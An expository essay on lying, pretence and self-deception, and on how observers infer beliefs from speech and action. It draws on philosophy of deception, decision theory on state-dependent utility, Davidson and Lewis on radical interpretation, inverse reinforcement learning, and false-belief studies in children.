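# Why deception is costly and how observers infer beliefs from speech and action

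## The question and the terms it needs

Deception is causing false beliefs in others. Mindreading, as psychologists and philosophers use the word, is the everyday practice of attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, mostly from what they say and do. The two subjects are connected because people treat each other according to the beliefs they attribute to each other. *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), an essay by the philosopher Eric Funkhouser on the blog Open for Debate, gives the examples of dropping an acquaintance for thinking that a woman's place is in the kitchen and hiring an applicant because he believes in himself. When beliefs bring such rewards and penalties, people have a reason to manage what others think they believe.

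Ruth is a hypothetical member of a local political party who wants standing in her branch. Many people in the branch believe that officials rigged the last election. We call this claim p and assume it is false. Ruth has seen enough of the evidence to doubt p, but the other members trust and promote people they think accept it, and cool towards people they think do not. She can say p without believing it, or she can come to believe it. Which would leave her worse off?

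If she says it without believing it, she has to speak and act as if it were true, and somebody may notice. If she comes to believe it, she has nothing left to hide, but the false belief can lead her to make decisions that hurt her. Funkhouser illustrates this second risk with a person whose scepticism about Covid wins his friends' approval and then leads him to refuse the vaccine.

The answer depends heavily on the people around her. If the other members could hear her words but learn nothing else about her, saying p would get her everything that believing p could, and she would have no reason of this kind to change her mind. If they could see her beliefs directly, she would benefit only if she believed p. An observer is anyone who tries to work out what another agent believes. Real observers fall somewhere between these two cases, and exactly where is an empirical question.

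Daniel Williams, also a philosopher, calls a belief socially adaptive when a person forms it partly because of how others will treat her for holding it. Ruth would have such a belief if she took the second course. *Socially adaptive belief* argues that people form these beliefs based on unconscious expectations about how others will react, and that others frequently reward groundless beliefs and punish reasonable ones. His shorter essay *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), on the same blog, sorts these beliefs into two kinds: those that a person gains from spreading, such as a flattering view of her own abilities, and those that display her traits and loyalties. Ruth's belief in p would belong mainly to the second kind. Some theorists add that believing can be easier than pretending.

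### Belief, profession and lying

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, which normally guides what a person infers and does. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, finds that philosophers broadly agree on something like this definition. They disagree about what having a particular belief consists in. Some focus on the state's role in producing behaviour, others on whether attributing the belief makes sense of the behaviour. On both views, a belief should show in behaviour, if only in what the believer asserts.

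A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. Ruth can badly want p to be true, since it would mean that her party really won, without taking it to be true. Beliefs and desires explain action together. In one of Funkhouser's examples, a turtle wants a worm, believes that a certain path leads to the worm, and so takes the path.

Profession is saying or showing that one believes something, whether or not one does. Ruth professes p when she repeats it at a meeting, and also when she wears a badge demanding a recount. (Whether everything that people profess for the sake of a group counts as belief is a dispute of its own; Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that people use two distinct concepts of belief in dealing with one another.)

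Lying is a narrower concept. The most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, she believes it to be false, she addresses it to another person, and she intends that person to believe it. A member who repeats p because she trusts the branch chair says something false but does not lie, because she believes it. A true statement can also be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. An observer who wants to detect lies therefore has to find out what the speaker believes, because checking the facts is not enough.

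Ruth's own case does not fit the definition neatly. If she says p to people who already accept it, she wants them to believe that *she* believes p, and is not trying to make them believe p itself. The Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly takes for an informer, that the organisation has no informers. The boss does not expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss believes it. Under the definition, the boss is trying to deceive but is not lying, and some philosophers have revised the definition because of such cases. On a looser definition, which avoids this difficulty, a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, normally made so that the hearer will believe it. If Ruth also says "I believe p", she lies on the strict definition too, because she wants her hearers to accept a false statement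 about herself.

In a stranger branch, nobody believes p, everybody knows that nobody does, and everybody still says it. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, considers the slogans that a totalitarian state forces its citizens to say, and finds it unclear whether these are lies. Roy Sorensen defines lying as just asserting what one does not believe, so he can more easily count such open falsehoods as lies. Either way, they deceive nobody about what the speaker believes. Ruth would gain nothing by believing p in such a branch, because the others reward only the words.

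### Deception, pretence and self-deception

A person can deceive without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend, Valentino, that week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a remark a palter. Ruth could also palter if someone asked whether she accepts p, by answering that nobody at the meeting has managed to refute it. Deception doesn't require words either. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. Unlike a lie, which is still a lie if no one believes it, deception has to succeed, so a trick that fools no one is only an attempt to deceive.

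Pretence, in the sense that matters for Ruth, is keeping up speech and conduct that fit a belief one does not have, in order to mislead. This aim separates her from an actor. An actor who cries that the enemy is at the gates is not trying to make the audience believe it, so he neither lies nor deceives. He could do both by using a line about the shortness of his life to convince the audience that he himself was dying. Ruth's performance also has no fixed end, because she has to keep it up for as long as she wants the standing.

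Now suppose Ruth talks herself into p. She reads the pamphlets that favour it, skips the court rulings that do not, and after some months believes it. This is self-deception, which means holding a belief because one wants it or finds it useful, despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. When she says p at the next meeting, she is not lying, and observers cannot detect a pretence because she is no longer pretending. Whether she is deceiving anyone depends on what deception requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

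### Whether deception needs an intention

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The definition requires intention in order to exclude accidents. For example, someone who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, may leave a hearer expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would call this inadvertent deception, but many others say that the speaker misled the hearer without deceiving him.

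Self-deception creates a paradox for the traditional definition. A self-deceiver would have to set out to make herself believe something she already believes to be false, without noticing her own plan. The usual solution is that self-deceivers act on purpose (Ruth chooses her pamphlets) but mislead themselves unintentionally and unknowingly. This removes the paradox, but Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, objects that it also makes self-deception an accident or a mistake, which he thinks no kind of deception can be.

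Krstić's alternative starts with deception in animals. A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* sees the flash of a male of another genus, *Photinus*, and answers it as a receptive *Photinus* female would. When the male comes down, she eats him. Biologists call this deception without assuming that the firefly intends to mislead. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), Krstić applies the same standard to people. He argues that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. He borrows a theory on which the function of a trait or habit is whatever it did in the past that explains why it spread or persisted. A trait or habit can acquire such a function through genetic selection, culture or learning.

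Krstić distinguishes the function of a deceptive act from its benefit. The firefly's benefit is a meal, which she gets by misleading her prey. A swindler might tell a man that a distant uncle has left him a fortune, and ask for ten dollars to cover the transfer. If the man believes the story, he has been deceived, even if he cannot pay. If he sees through it but pays out of pity, the swindler gets the money without deceiving him.

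The benefit and the function are separate, so a person can have the benefit in mind and be unaware of the function. Krstić describes a worn-down academic who follows the standard advice for job interviews and presents himself as a calm, confident professional. He wants the job and may never think of himself as misleading anyone. But performances of this kind persist because committees hire the people they take to be calm and confident. Krstić calls him *deceptive* and keeps the word *deceitful* for those who intend to mislead. He also discusses the women of Renaissance Venice who dilated their pupils with belladonna. He argues that they thought large pupils beautiful in themselves, while others were attracted by a false impression of sexual arousal. This example depends on the hypothesis about attraction being correct, so the job candidate makes the point with less speculation.

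A critic can reply that the candidate surely foresees and accepts that the committee will misjudge him, which is close to intending it. Krstić allows that this is true of some candidates, but holds that others never infer that this will happen. He also faces a charge of circularity, since he uses the cases to support the account and the account to show that the cases are deception. He answers that the rival theories of animal deception would classify the cases in the same way. This will persuade only those who already think that a theory built for fireflies and snakes should determine what counts as deception among people, and a defender of the traditional definition can reject that assumption. The dispute is partly about what the word "deception" means and partly about whether to look for deception in what the agent had in mind or in what has kept the behaviour going.

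The difference is considerable for people who deceive themselves. Krstić imagines a middle-aged television host who wears makeup to look younger and eventually comes to believe that his body really is younger than his age. The host is sincere, but on the functional account he still deceives his viewers.

Once Ruth believes p, the members who take her for a believer are right, so she misleads nobody about her own mind. But if p is false, she may still mislead people about p. Suppose that she and others keep repeating p because newcomers who accept it bring in money and votes. The newcomers' false belief then explains why the group keeps repeating p, and on the functional account Ruth's sincere speech deceives them. On the traditional account she is spreading an error that she shares. She does not lie on either account, and an observer who watches her for signs of insincerity will find none.

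### Signals and cues

Observers cannot see another person's beliefs directly, so they must infer them from outward evidence, and it matters whether that evidence exists to inform them. Funkhouser defines a signal as anything that design or selection has shaped to communicate information, so that some receiver will detect it and change what it does as a result. A cue also carries information but does not exist for that purpose.

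The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the distinction with a tiger and a deer. The tiger scratches a tree trunk as high as it can reach, and other tigers learn that a large animal claims the territory. The marks satisfy all three parts of the definition. An injured deer limps, and a wolf learns that it will be easy prey. The limp is just as informative, but nothing has shaped it to inform wolves, and the deer would do better without it. Among people, a student who wears a T-shirt with her favourite band on it, hoping to meet others who like the same music, is sending a signal. A naturally loud voice that suggests good health is a cue. *The Indexical Voice* points out that cues can turn into signals once their owners begin to display or exaggerate them for their own benefit.

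Evolutionary biologists often define signals more strictly than Funkhouser does. John Maynard Smith and David Harper require that the act or structure evolved because of its effect on others, and that the receivers' response evolved too. Funkhouser's definition also allows signals to arise through culture and individual learning, because he thinks a belief can itself be a signal. Beliefs that people discuss and display can come to exist partly because they inform others about the believer. For example, someone might deny climate change because the denial marks him as a committed Republican. Ruth's belief about the best route home from work is not a candidate, because few people care what she believes about it.

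In Ruth's case, her words signal a belief, and the belief signals loyalty. The first signal fails if she is pretending, because she says p without believing it. The second can fail even if she is sincere, because someone may hold the belief that marks a loyal member and still prove unreliable when the branch needs her. The members would like a signal as hard to fake as the tiger's, which only a large tiger can leave so high on the trunk. Anyone can say p, so they have reason to watch for cues that Ruth does not control.

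## Explaining actions by beliefs and desires

The members of Ruth's branch can watch what she does as well as listen to what she says. To infer her beliefs from her actions, they can look for a belief and a desire that together explain what she did. In a belief-desire explanation, she wants G, believes doing A will bring about G, and so does A. If Ruth takes an umbrella to work, the explanation might be that she wants to stay dry, expects rain and believes the umbrella will protect her. Someone who was sure of rain but enjoyed getting wet would leave the umbrella at home.

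When we say that someone had a certain belief and desire "and so" acted, we may mean that the belief and desire caused the act, or that they made it reasonable for someone who had them. Suppose Ruth goes to the branch picnic. She thinks that going will please the chair, and she knows that an old friend will be there. Either consideration makes going reasonable, but perhaps she went only because of the friend. The philosopher Donald Davidson concluded from cases like this that the reason a person acts on must also be a cause of the act. An observer can often see that a belief and desire would make an act reasonable. It is harder to find out whether they caused it, but the other branch members need to know this to predict what Ruth will do next.

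Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, describes a view that philosophers developed around the 1970s, on which attributing mental states is an inference to the best explanation. We suppose that someone has certain beliefs and desires because this explains her actions better than the alternatives do. These explanations are loose, however, because the same beliefs and desires can make several actions reasonable. Morton imagines someone who wants a small cup of coffee and has enough coins for a machine that sells large ones. She might buy a large cup and drink half, buy one and sell half, or wait until somebody else buys one and offer to pay for half. Yet we often know what people will do, and Morton's explanation is that we expect them to follow the same line of thought we would.

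### What an observer discovers

Suppose the members conclude that Ruth believes it will rain. What they have discovered depends on what a belief is. On a dispositional account, believing it will rain consists in being disposed to behave and react in certain ways, such as taking an umbrella, bringing in the washing, saying yes when asked if it will rain, and being surprised by a clear sky. A functional account also includes what causes the belief and how it interacts with other mental states. Forecasts and dark clouds tend to produce the belief, which tends to make a person carry an umbrella when combined with a desire to stay dry. On both accounts, the members have inferred a state Ruth is in, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. She is in that state whether or not anyone infers it, and the evidence for it can be misleading.

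Interpretationists, of whom Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best known, hold that to have a belief is, roughly, to be an agent whose behaviour makes best sense if an interpreter attributes that belief, as part of a whole account of what the agent thinks and wants. An interpreter who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance works out what a rational agent in that position would believe and want, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants. Someone who instead predicts a thing's movements from its physical make-up takes what Dennett calls the physical stance. On this view, the members have discovered a pattern in Ruth's behaviour that they could not describe without talking of beliefs and desires.

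The accounts can disagree when two interpretations fit all the behaviour equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the problem to W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit", but "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" would fit his behaviour just as well, since one is present whenever the other is. Quine thought there was no fact about which translation was right. Quine's student Davidson extended the inquiry to what speakers believe, and also accepted that rival interpretations would always remain. Someone who thinks of a belief as an inner state can reply that the agent may be in one state and not the other, even if no observer could ever tell.

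In cases of pretence, this disagreement matters only if the pretender would never behave differently from a believer, even in private, and Ruth is not like that. An interpretationist need not say that Ruth believes p as soon as she has fooled her branch, because the best interpretation has to cover everything she does and would do, including what she reads at home and what she would tell her sister. On either account, the members can be wrong about her because they see only part of her conduct.

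### One umbrella, many explanations

A single action leaves the belief open even when the observer knows that the agent is rational. Decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty, makes this exact. An option's expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest total. Let r be the probability that Ruth gives to rain, w the strength of her dislike of getting wet, and c the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. If she takes the umbrella she bears the nuisance whatever the weather, so the expected utility is −c. If she leaves it, she gets wet with probability r, so the expected utility is −(r × w). She therefore takes it when

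r × w > c.

If c is 1, Ruth takes the umbrella when rw is greater than 1. She takes it if she thinks rain unlikely (r = 0.1) but hates getting wet (w = 20), because rw is 2. She also takes it if she thinks rain likely (r = 0.8) and minds getting wet only a little (w = 2), because rw is 1.6. But if r were 0.1 and w were 2, rw would be only 0.2 and she would leave it at home. An observer who sees the umbrella can rule out combinations like the last one, but learns nothing more about r and w than that their product is greater than c.

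Other actions can narrow this down. If Ruth often walks her dog through drizzle without a hood, she probably doesn't mind getting wet, and the umbrella then suggests that she expects rain. But the observer has to assume that she feels the same about getting wet on the way to work, when she is in office clothes. Each further action helps only if the observer assumes that something stayed the same.

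### The dollar that is worth more in the rain

An observer can try to get round the difficulty by offering bets, because the observer can choose the prizes. Bruno de Finetti held that the conditions on which someone would bet on an event reveal the probability she gives it. Leonard Savage later proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why such choices don't by themselves reveal her probabilities if the value she places on a prize may depend on which event occurs.

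Suppose we offer Ruth a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it is dry, and she is indifferent. Let r be the probability she gives to rain. If a dollar has the same value v to her in both cases, then r × v = (1 − r) × v, so r is 0.5. But perhaps a dollar is worth more to her when it rains, because she needs bus fare. If it is worth three times as much, then r × 3v = (1 − r) × v, so r is 0.25. She would be indifferent in either case.

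Baccelli proves that offering more bets, with different prizes, does not help. If one set of probabilities and values fits a person's choices, any other probabilities can fit them too, as long as none is zero. The value of every prize in each state of the world has to be multiplied by the old probability of that state divided by the new one. Probability times value then stays the same in every state, so every option keeps its expected utility and the person makes the same choices. In Ruth's case the multiplier is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for rain and 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for dry weather, which makes a dollar worth three times as much in the rain. Her choices would fit even a probability of 0.01 for rain, if a dollar were worth 99 times as much to her when it rained.

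Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Baccelli stresses that no choice supports this assumption, and an illustration he takes from Schervish and colleagues shows how arbitrary it can be. Suppose a crown will be worth one mark if a certain event happens and half a mark if it doesn't. A woman is indifferent between winning a small sum in crowns if the event happens and winning the same sum if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that crowns keep their value concludes that she gives the event a probability of one half. If the prizes were in marks, she would prefer to win when the event didn't happen, because each mark would then buy two crowns. An observer who assumed that marks keep their value would conclude that she gives the event a probability of one third, even though her opinion of the event is the same in both tests.

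### Ramsey's neutral propositions

Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring belief by choice in "Truth and Probability", had seen that people might care about the event they are betting on. His remedy was to begin with a proposition that the person does not care about either way, which he called ethically neutral. The fall of a coin is a plausible example. Suppose that Ruth prefers cake to an apple, but is indifferent between "cake if heads, apple if tails" and "apple if heads, cake if tails". Let h be the probability she gives to heads. Then

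h × cake + (1 − h) × apple = h × apple + (1 − h) × cake,

and since she does not value the two equally, h must be 0.5. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* makes clear where neutrality comes in. Without it, cake-with-heads could have a different value from cake-with-tails, and the equation would no longer force h to be 0.5. Once the observer has a proposition of probability one half, gambles on it can measure how much more Ruth wants one thing than another, and those measurements then give her probabilities for everything else.

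Baccelli objects that the observer cannot tell from Ruth's choices that the coin is neutral. Some of Ramsey's successors define a neutral event by the indifference that the observer sees, but Ruth would show the same indifference if she gave heads a probability of one third and the prizes were worth twice as much to her when the coin landed heads. Ramsey himself required that the person not care whether the event happens. That is a fact about what she wants, and Baccelli thinks relying on it amounts to assuming the problem is already solved.

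The assumption seems safe for an ordinary coin, since few people care how coins fall. It is much less safe for the claims that matter to Ruth's branch. If she wins a dollar because officials turn out to have rigged the election, the political victory or scandal that comes with it may make the dollar worth more or less to her. Ramsey could allow for this by treating "a dollar and a rigged election" as a single outcome and using the coin to measure its value. But that would require offering Ruth a gamble in which the coin decides whether officials rigged the election. Nobody can do that, so the observer would have to ask her what she would choose, and she could lie.

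In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott removes a doubtful assumption from Ramsey's mathematics by replacing his system with one that needs no ethically neutral propositions. An observer still has to decide whether the numbers that fit a person's choices also describe her mind. A draft paper, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, draws this distinction, noting that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

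Baccelli considers two further remedies. One is to accept what people say about their beliefs as evidence. Many economists reject this on principle, and anyone worried about deception has reason to distrust it, since a pretender controls what she says. The other applies to people who can influence the event. A candidate who stands to win money if she is elected may campaign harder than one who stands to win money if she loses, so the probability of her election depends on which bet she holds. The rescaling trick is then harder to apply, because hiding a change of probability generally requires a different multiplier under each bet. If we assume that the value of a dollar does not depend on which bet she took, and if her influence is varied enough, we can determine her probabilities from her choices.

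Baccelli shows that the same mathematics applies to some people who cannot influence the event and do not maximise expected utility, such as someone who works with a range of probabilities and judges each option by the one least favourable to it. Some economists had thought that an observer could infer a person's probabilities from her choices only if she could influence the event. But Baccelli warns that a range inferred in this way may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. If a person maximises expected utility and cannot affect the event, her choices alone do not determine her probabilities.

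### Charity and the assumption of rationality

Davidson's remedy was to restrict the beliefs that an interpreter may attribute. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that an interpreter who understands neither the speaker's language nor her mind has to work out meanings and beliefs together, because he cannot know in detail beforehand what she believes. If a man says "Gavagai" when no rabbit is there, the word may not mean "rabbit", or he may wrongly believe that there is one. Davidson's principle of charity says that the interpreter should prefer accounts on which the speaker is mostly right. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes Davidson's aim of finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards.

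Charity gives a definite answer in the umbrella case. If we think rain is likely, we attribute that opinion to Ruth too, and infer that she only mildly dislikes getting wet. Morton observes that people do something like this without thinking. They start from their own beliefs and desires and adjust when someone's behavior doesn't fit.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that attributing beliefs requires charity. If it did, he argues, believers would have to be mostly right, and we could not raise the traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds. He finds this absurd because the worries plainly do arise. A follower of Davidson could accept the consequence and say that the sceptic's worry was confused. But a milder version of McGinn's complaint applies to everyday observers, because people do make large errors and charity makes those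 errors harder to see.

Lewis tried to do better. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history, everything that has reached his senses and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts settle what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He proposes six constraints, drawn from common sense:

- Charity: Karl should come out believing and wanting what he ought to, in our opinion. Lewis adds that we should attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training.
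- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that no alternative has a higher expected utility.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to should normally want to say only what is true, and expect the same of each other.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.
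- Triangle: he should have the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Rationalization alone lets us infer only that r × w > c. Lewis's version of charity lets us infer more, because it uses the information Karl received as well as his behavior. If he heard a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain, and we would have believed it, we can set r at 0.8 without looking at the umbrella. The same reasoning would help with the dollar. The inference from the forecast fails if Karl has learned to distrust forecasts. Lewis accepts that training can change how people reason and what they value, so he requires only an approximate match between Karl and us. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also concedes that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl as though Karl were the only one of his kind.

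Charity can also lead two observers of Ruth to opposite conclusions, even when both follow Davidson's advice. The members of her branch think any sensible person can see that p is true, so they read her badge charitably as a sign that she believes p. An outsider who knows that she has read the court rulings would think a reasonable person with her evidence doubts p, and would look for another reason for the badge.

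Lewis's exception for deception and secrecy raises a similar difficulty. To know whether Ruth's words reflect her beliefs, an observer must know whether she has a reason to deceive, which depends on what she believes and wants. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes from his behaviour and evidence before interpreting his words. This order helps an observer who suspects a lie, but the observer must then rely entirely on actions, which are consistent with many different beliefs.

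Dennett's assumption of rationality is similarly incomplete. Both explanations of the umbrella describe a rational woman, so the assumption is not enough to choose between them unless the interpreter also decides what she ought to believe given her evidence, and the choice then depends on something close to Lewis's charity. The assumption can also produce false readings. If Ruth forgets her umbrella on a wet morning, an interpreter who insists that she is rational must say that she did not expect rain or did not mind it. People forget, miscalculate and give in to temptation, and an observer who allows for this has another unknown to infer.

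### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who does not assume rationality could rely on simplicity instead. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program infers what people want from what they do, but they also apply their conclusion to human observers.

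They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation and so represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and all her failings, including biases and false beliefs. Unlike any real observer, the observer in their model already knows what she would do in every situation. He only has to divide her behaviour into a reward function and a planner.

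Without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer a person's desires from her behaviour, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. Ruth might want to get soaked but have a planner that makes her carry an umbrella anyway. Such explanations look contrived, and one would expect a preference for simplicity to rule them out.

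Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. They then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and just behaves that way.
- She wants, in each situation, to do exactly what she does there, and always takes the action that scores highest at once.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action that scores lowest.

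A program for any of these absurd explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. Every explanation that fits must also generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that description, and the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Every sensible explanation also has an alternative about as long, in which she has the opposite desires and a planner that systematically defeats them. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to stay dry and is good at it, or wants to get wet and always fails.

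These results hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. They go further and conjecture that a sensible explanation will be considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because an accurate account of human bias needs a great deal of detail (an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, for instance) and because people disagree about what is rational. The inverted twin is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity without this conjecture.

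In their poker example, opposite beliefs and desires can explain the same action. Alice holds a full house, three kings and two tens. She can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. One explanation is that she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Another is that she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and judges from his manner that she will probably lose.

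An investigator could look inside Alice. If her decision procedure estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, that would support the first explanation. But the investigator would have to know which of her internal states represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and that is another problem of interpretation. The investigator could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob holds. If she folds a winning hand, she probably isn't playing for money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that it already relies on many assumptions about what people are like.

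Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. An observer might assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with some random error. This rules out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and consistently acts against those desires, but it misleads the observer when someone keeps making the same mistake. Other researchers model particular failings, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them along with the person's preferences. Probabilistic models of mindreading also begin with assumptions about what agents tend to want and how well they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others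 want and when others are being irrational. These shared assumptions make everyday mindreading possible, but they may not be true of a particular person.

### What a pretender needs observers to accept

A pretender takes advantage of this. She does something that both a believer and a non-believer could have reason to do, and relies on observers to explain it by the wrong belief and desire. Suppose that Ruth gives ten dollars to a fund for a recount. Let b be the probability that she gives to p, g the value to her of supporting a recount if p is true, and s the value of the standing that the gift brings her, with g and s measured in dollars. She gives if

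(b × g) + s > 10.

A member who does not think about standing treats s as zero. If he assumes that g is 20, he concludes that b is above 0.5, meaning that Ruth thinks p is more likely than not. But if s is really 15, she would give the money even if she were certain that p was false, so his conclusion, though correctly reasoned, rests on a mistaken view of what she wants.

Pretending to have a belief therefore usually involves hiding a desire or pretending to have a different one. Ruth has to seem to care about the recount, because a person who believed p but didn't care would keep her ten dollars. She also has to keep the members from attributing her behavior to a wish for status. Their own conviction helps her, because they think it natural for a sensible person to accept p.

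The same inequality creates a problem for sincere members, because if everyone knows that donors get promoted, even a sincere member's gift is weak evidence of belief. An anonymous gift would be better evidence because s would be close to zero, but Ruth's fellow members would have to find out about it without her knowing that they could.

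## Inferring beliefs from what an agent does

Ruth's fellow members don't know any decision theory, but they attribute beliefs to her, often within seconds of seeing what she does. Psychologists have studied how people do this, how early in life they start, and what they assume about the agent.

### Three ways of reading behaviour

An observer can predict what an agent will do without supposing that it believes anything. Funkhouser distinguishes three degrees of skill in observers, drawing on work by the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra. The least skilled observer knows only regularities. For example, an animal may learn that bared teeth usually come before an attack, and back away without understanding that the other animal has a goal.

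An observer who takes what Gergely and Csibra call the teleological stance sees behaviour as directed at a goal. She expects an agent to take an efficient route to the goal, going round a wall if one is in the way and straight ahead if not. She bases this expectation on the actual circumstances. A mentalistic observer also considers what the agent believes the circumstances are, so she can expect an agent with a false belief to do something that will not work.

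Psychologists use the Sally-Anne task to test whether a child can predict what someone will do from what that person believes. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble, and the experimenter asks where she will look. An observer who takes the teleological stance will say the box, because going there is the efficient way to get the marble. An observer who has noticed that people usually go to the things they want will also say the box. A mentalistic observer will say the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble and believes it is where she left it.

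An observer could also predict that Sally will look in the basket without attributing any belief to her, if the observer had learned that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule works in the basic task, but it would fail if somebody had told Sally about the move.

Ruth's pretence works only on mentalistic observers, because nobody else attributes beliefs to her.

### When children pass

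Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published an earlier story with the same design in 1983. A boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) reports that most three-year-olds say Maxi will look where the chocolate is now, while many four-year-olds say he will look where he left it. Researchers have often replicated this change at about age four.

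Infants can't answer questions, so experimenters record where they look and for how long. *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) describes the best-known experiment, published by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon in 2005. Infants of 15 months saw an actor watch a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while something blocked the actor's view. When she reappeared, the infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the slice was, than if she reached into the green one. When she had seen the slice move, the pattern reversed. If infants look longer at what surprises them, these infants expected the actor to act on her belief, even when it was false.

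Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman replied that the infants might have learned only that people look for objects where they last saw them. Each side claimed to have the simpler explanation, and Apperly and Butterfill conclude that appealing to simplicity will not settle the dispute.

A different method records whether children look ahead to where someone is about to act. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked towards where an agent with a false belief would search. This became a main piece of evidence for mindreading in very young children, but later studies have failed to replicate it. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two such failures, one with two- to three-year-olds and one with 25-month-olds. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate,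 Senju and Csibra (2007)*, then tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. The team, which included Southgate and Csibra, kept as closely as possible to the original films and procedure. Only about half the children looked towards where the agent was about to act. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict actions, so it cannot test whether they understand false beliefs.

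A much larger project, ManyBabies 2, began with an easier distinction, between an agent who knows where something is and one who doesn't. According to its German funder, the DFG, 47 laboratories in 17 countries collected the data. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The adults' eye movements differed between the two cases. The toddlers' eye movements did not differ in the predicted way, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to an agent's goal. The project has not yet tested false beliefs, and its toddlers may have understood more than their eye movements showed.

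These failures do not refute Onishi and Baillargeon, who measured how long infants kept looking after they saw an action. Other methods have also produced positive results. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) found that toddlers judged agents by their intentions when a false belief about a toy's location had spoiled the outcome. But the case for mindreading before the age of three is weaker than it seemed in 2007. Funkhouser, who relies on Onishi and Baillargeon, says that children acquire the ability at around 15 months. If the true age is four, his account of belief signals loses little, because the people in Ruth's branch are all older than that.

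### Two systems for tracking beliefs

Apperly and Butterfill propose that the infant and preschool results seem to conflict because people have two ways of tracking beliefs. They got the idea from research on number. A 14-month-old who has seen three objects go into a box tends to reach in three times, but one who has seen four go in tends to reach in only once. Adults without time to count can also judge exact numbers only up to three or four. People seem to keep a fast, limited system from infancy and add a slower one when they learn to count.

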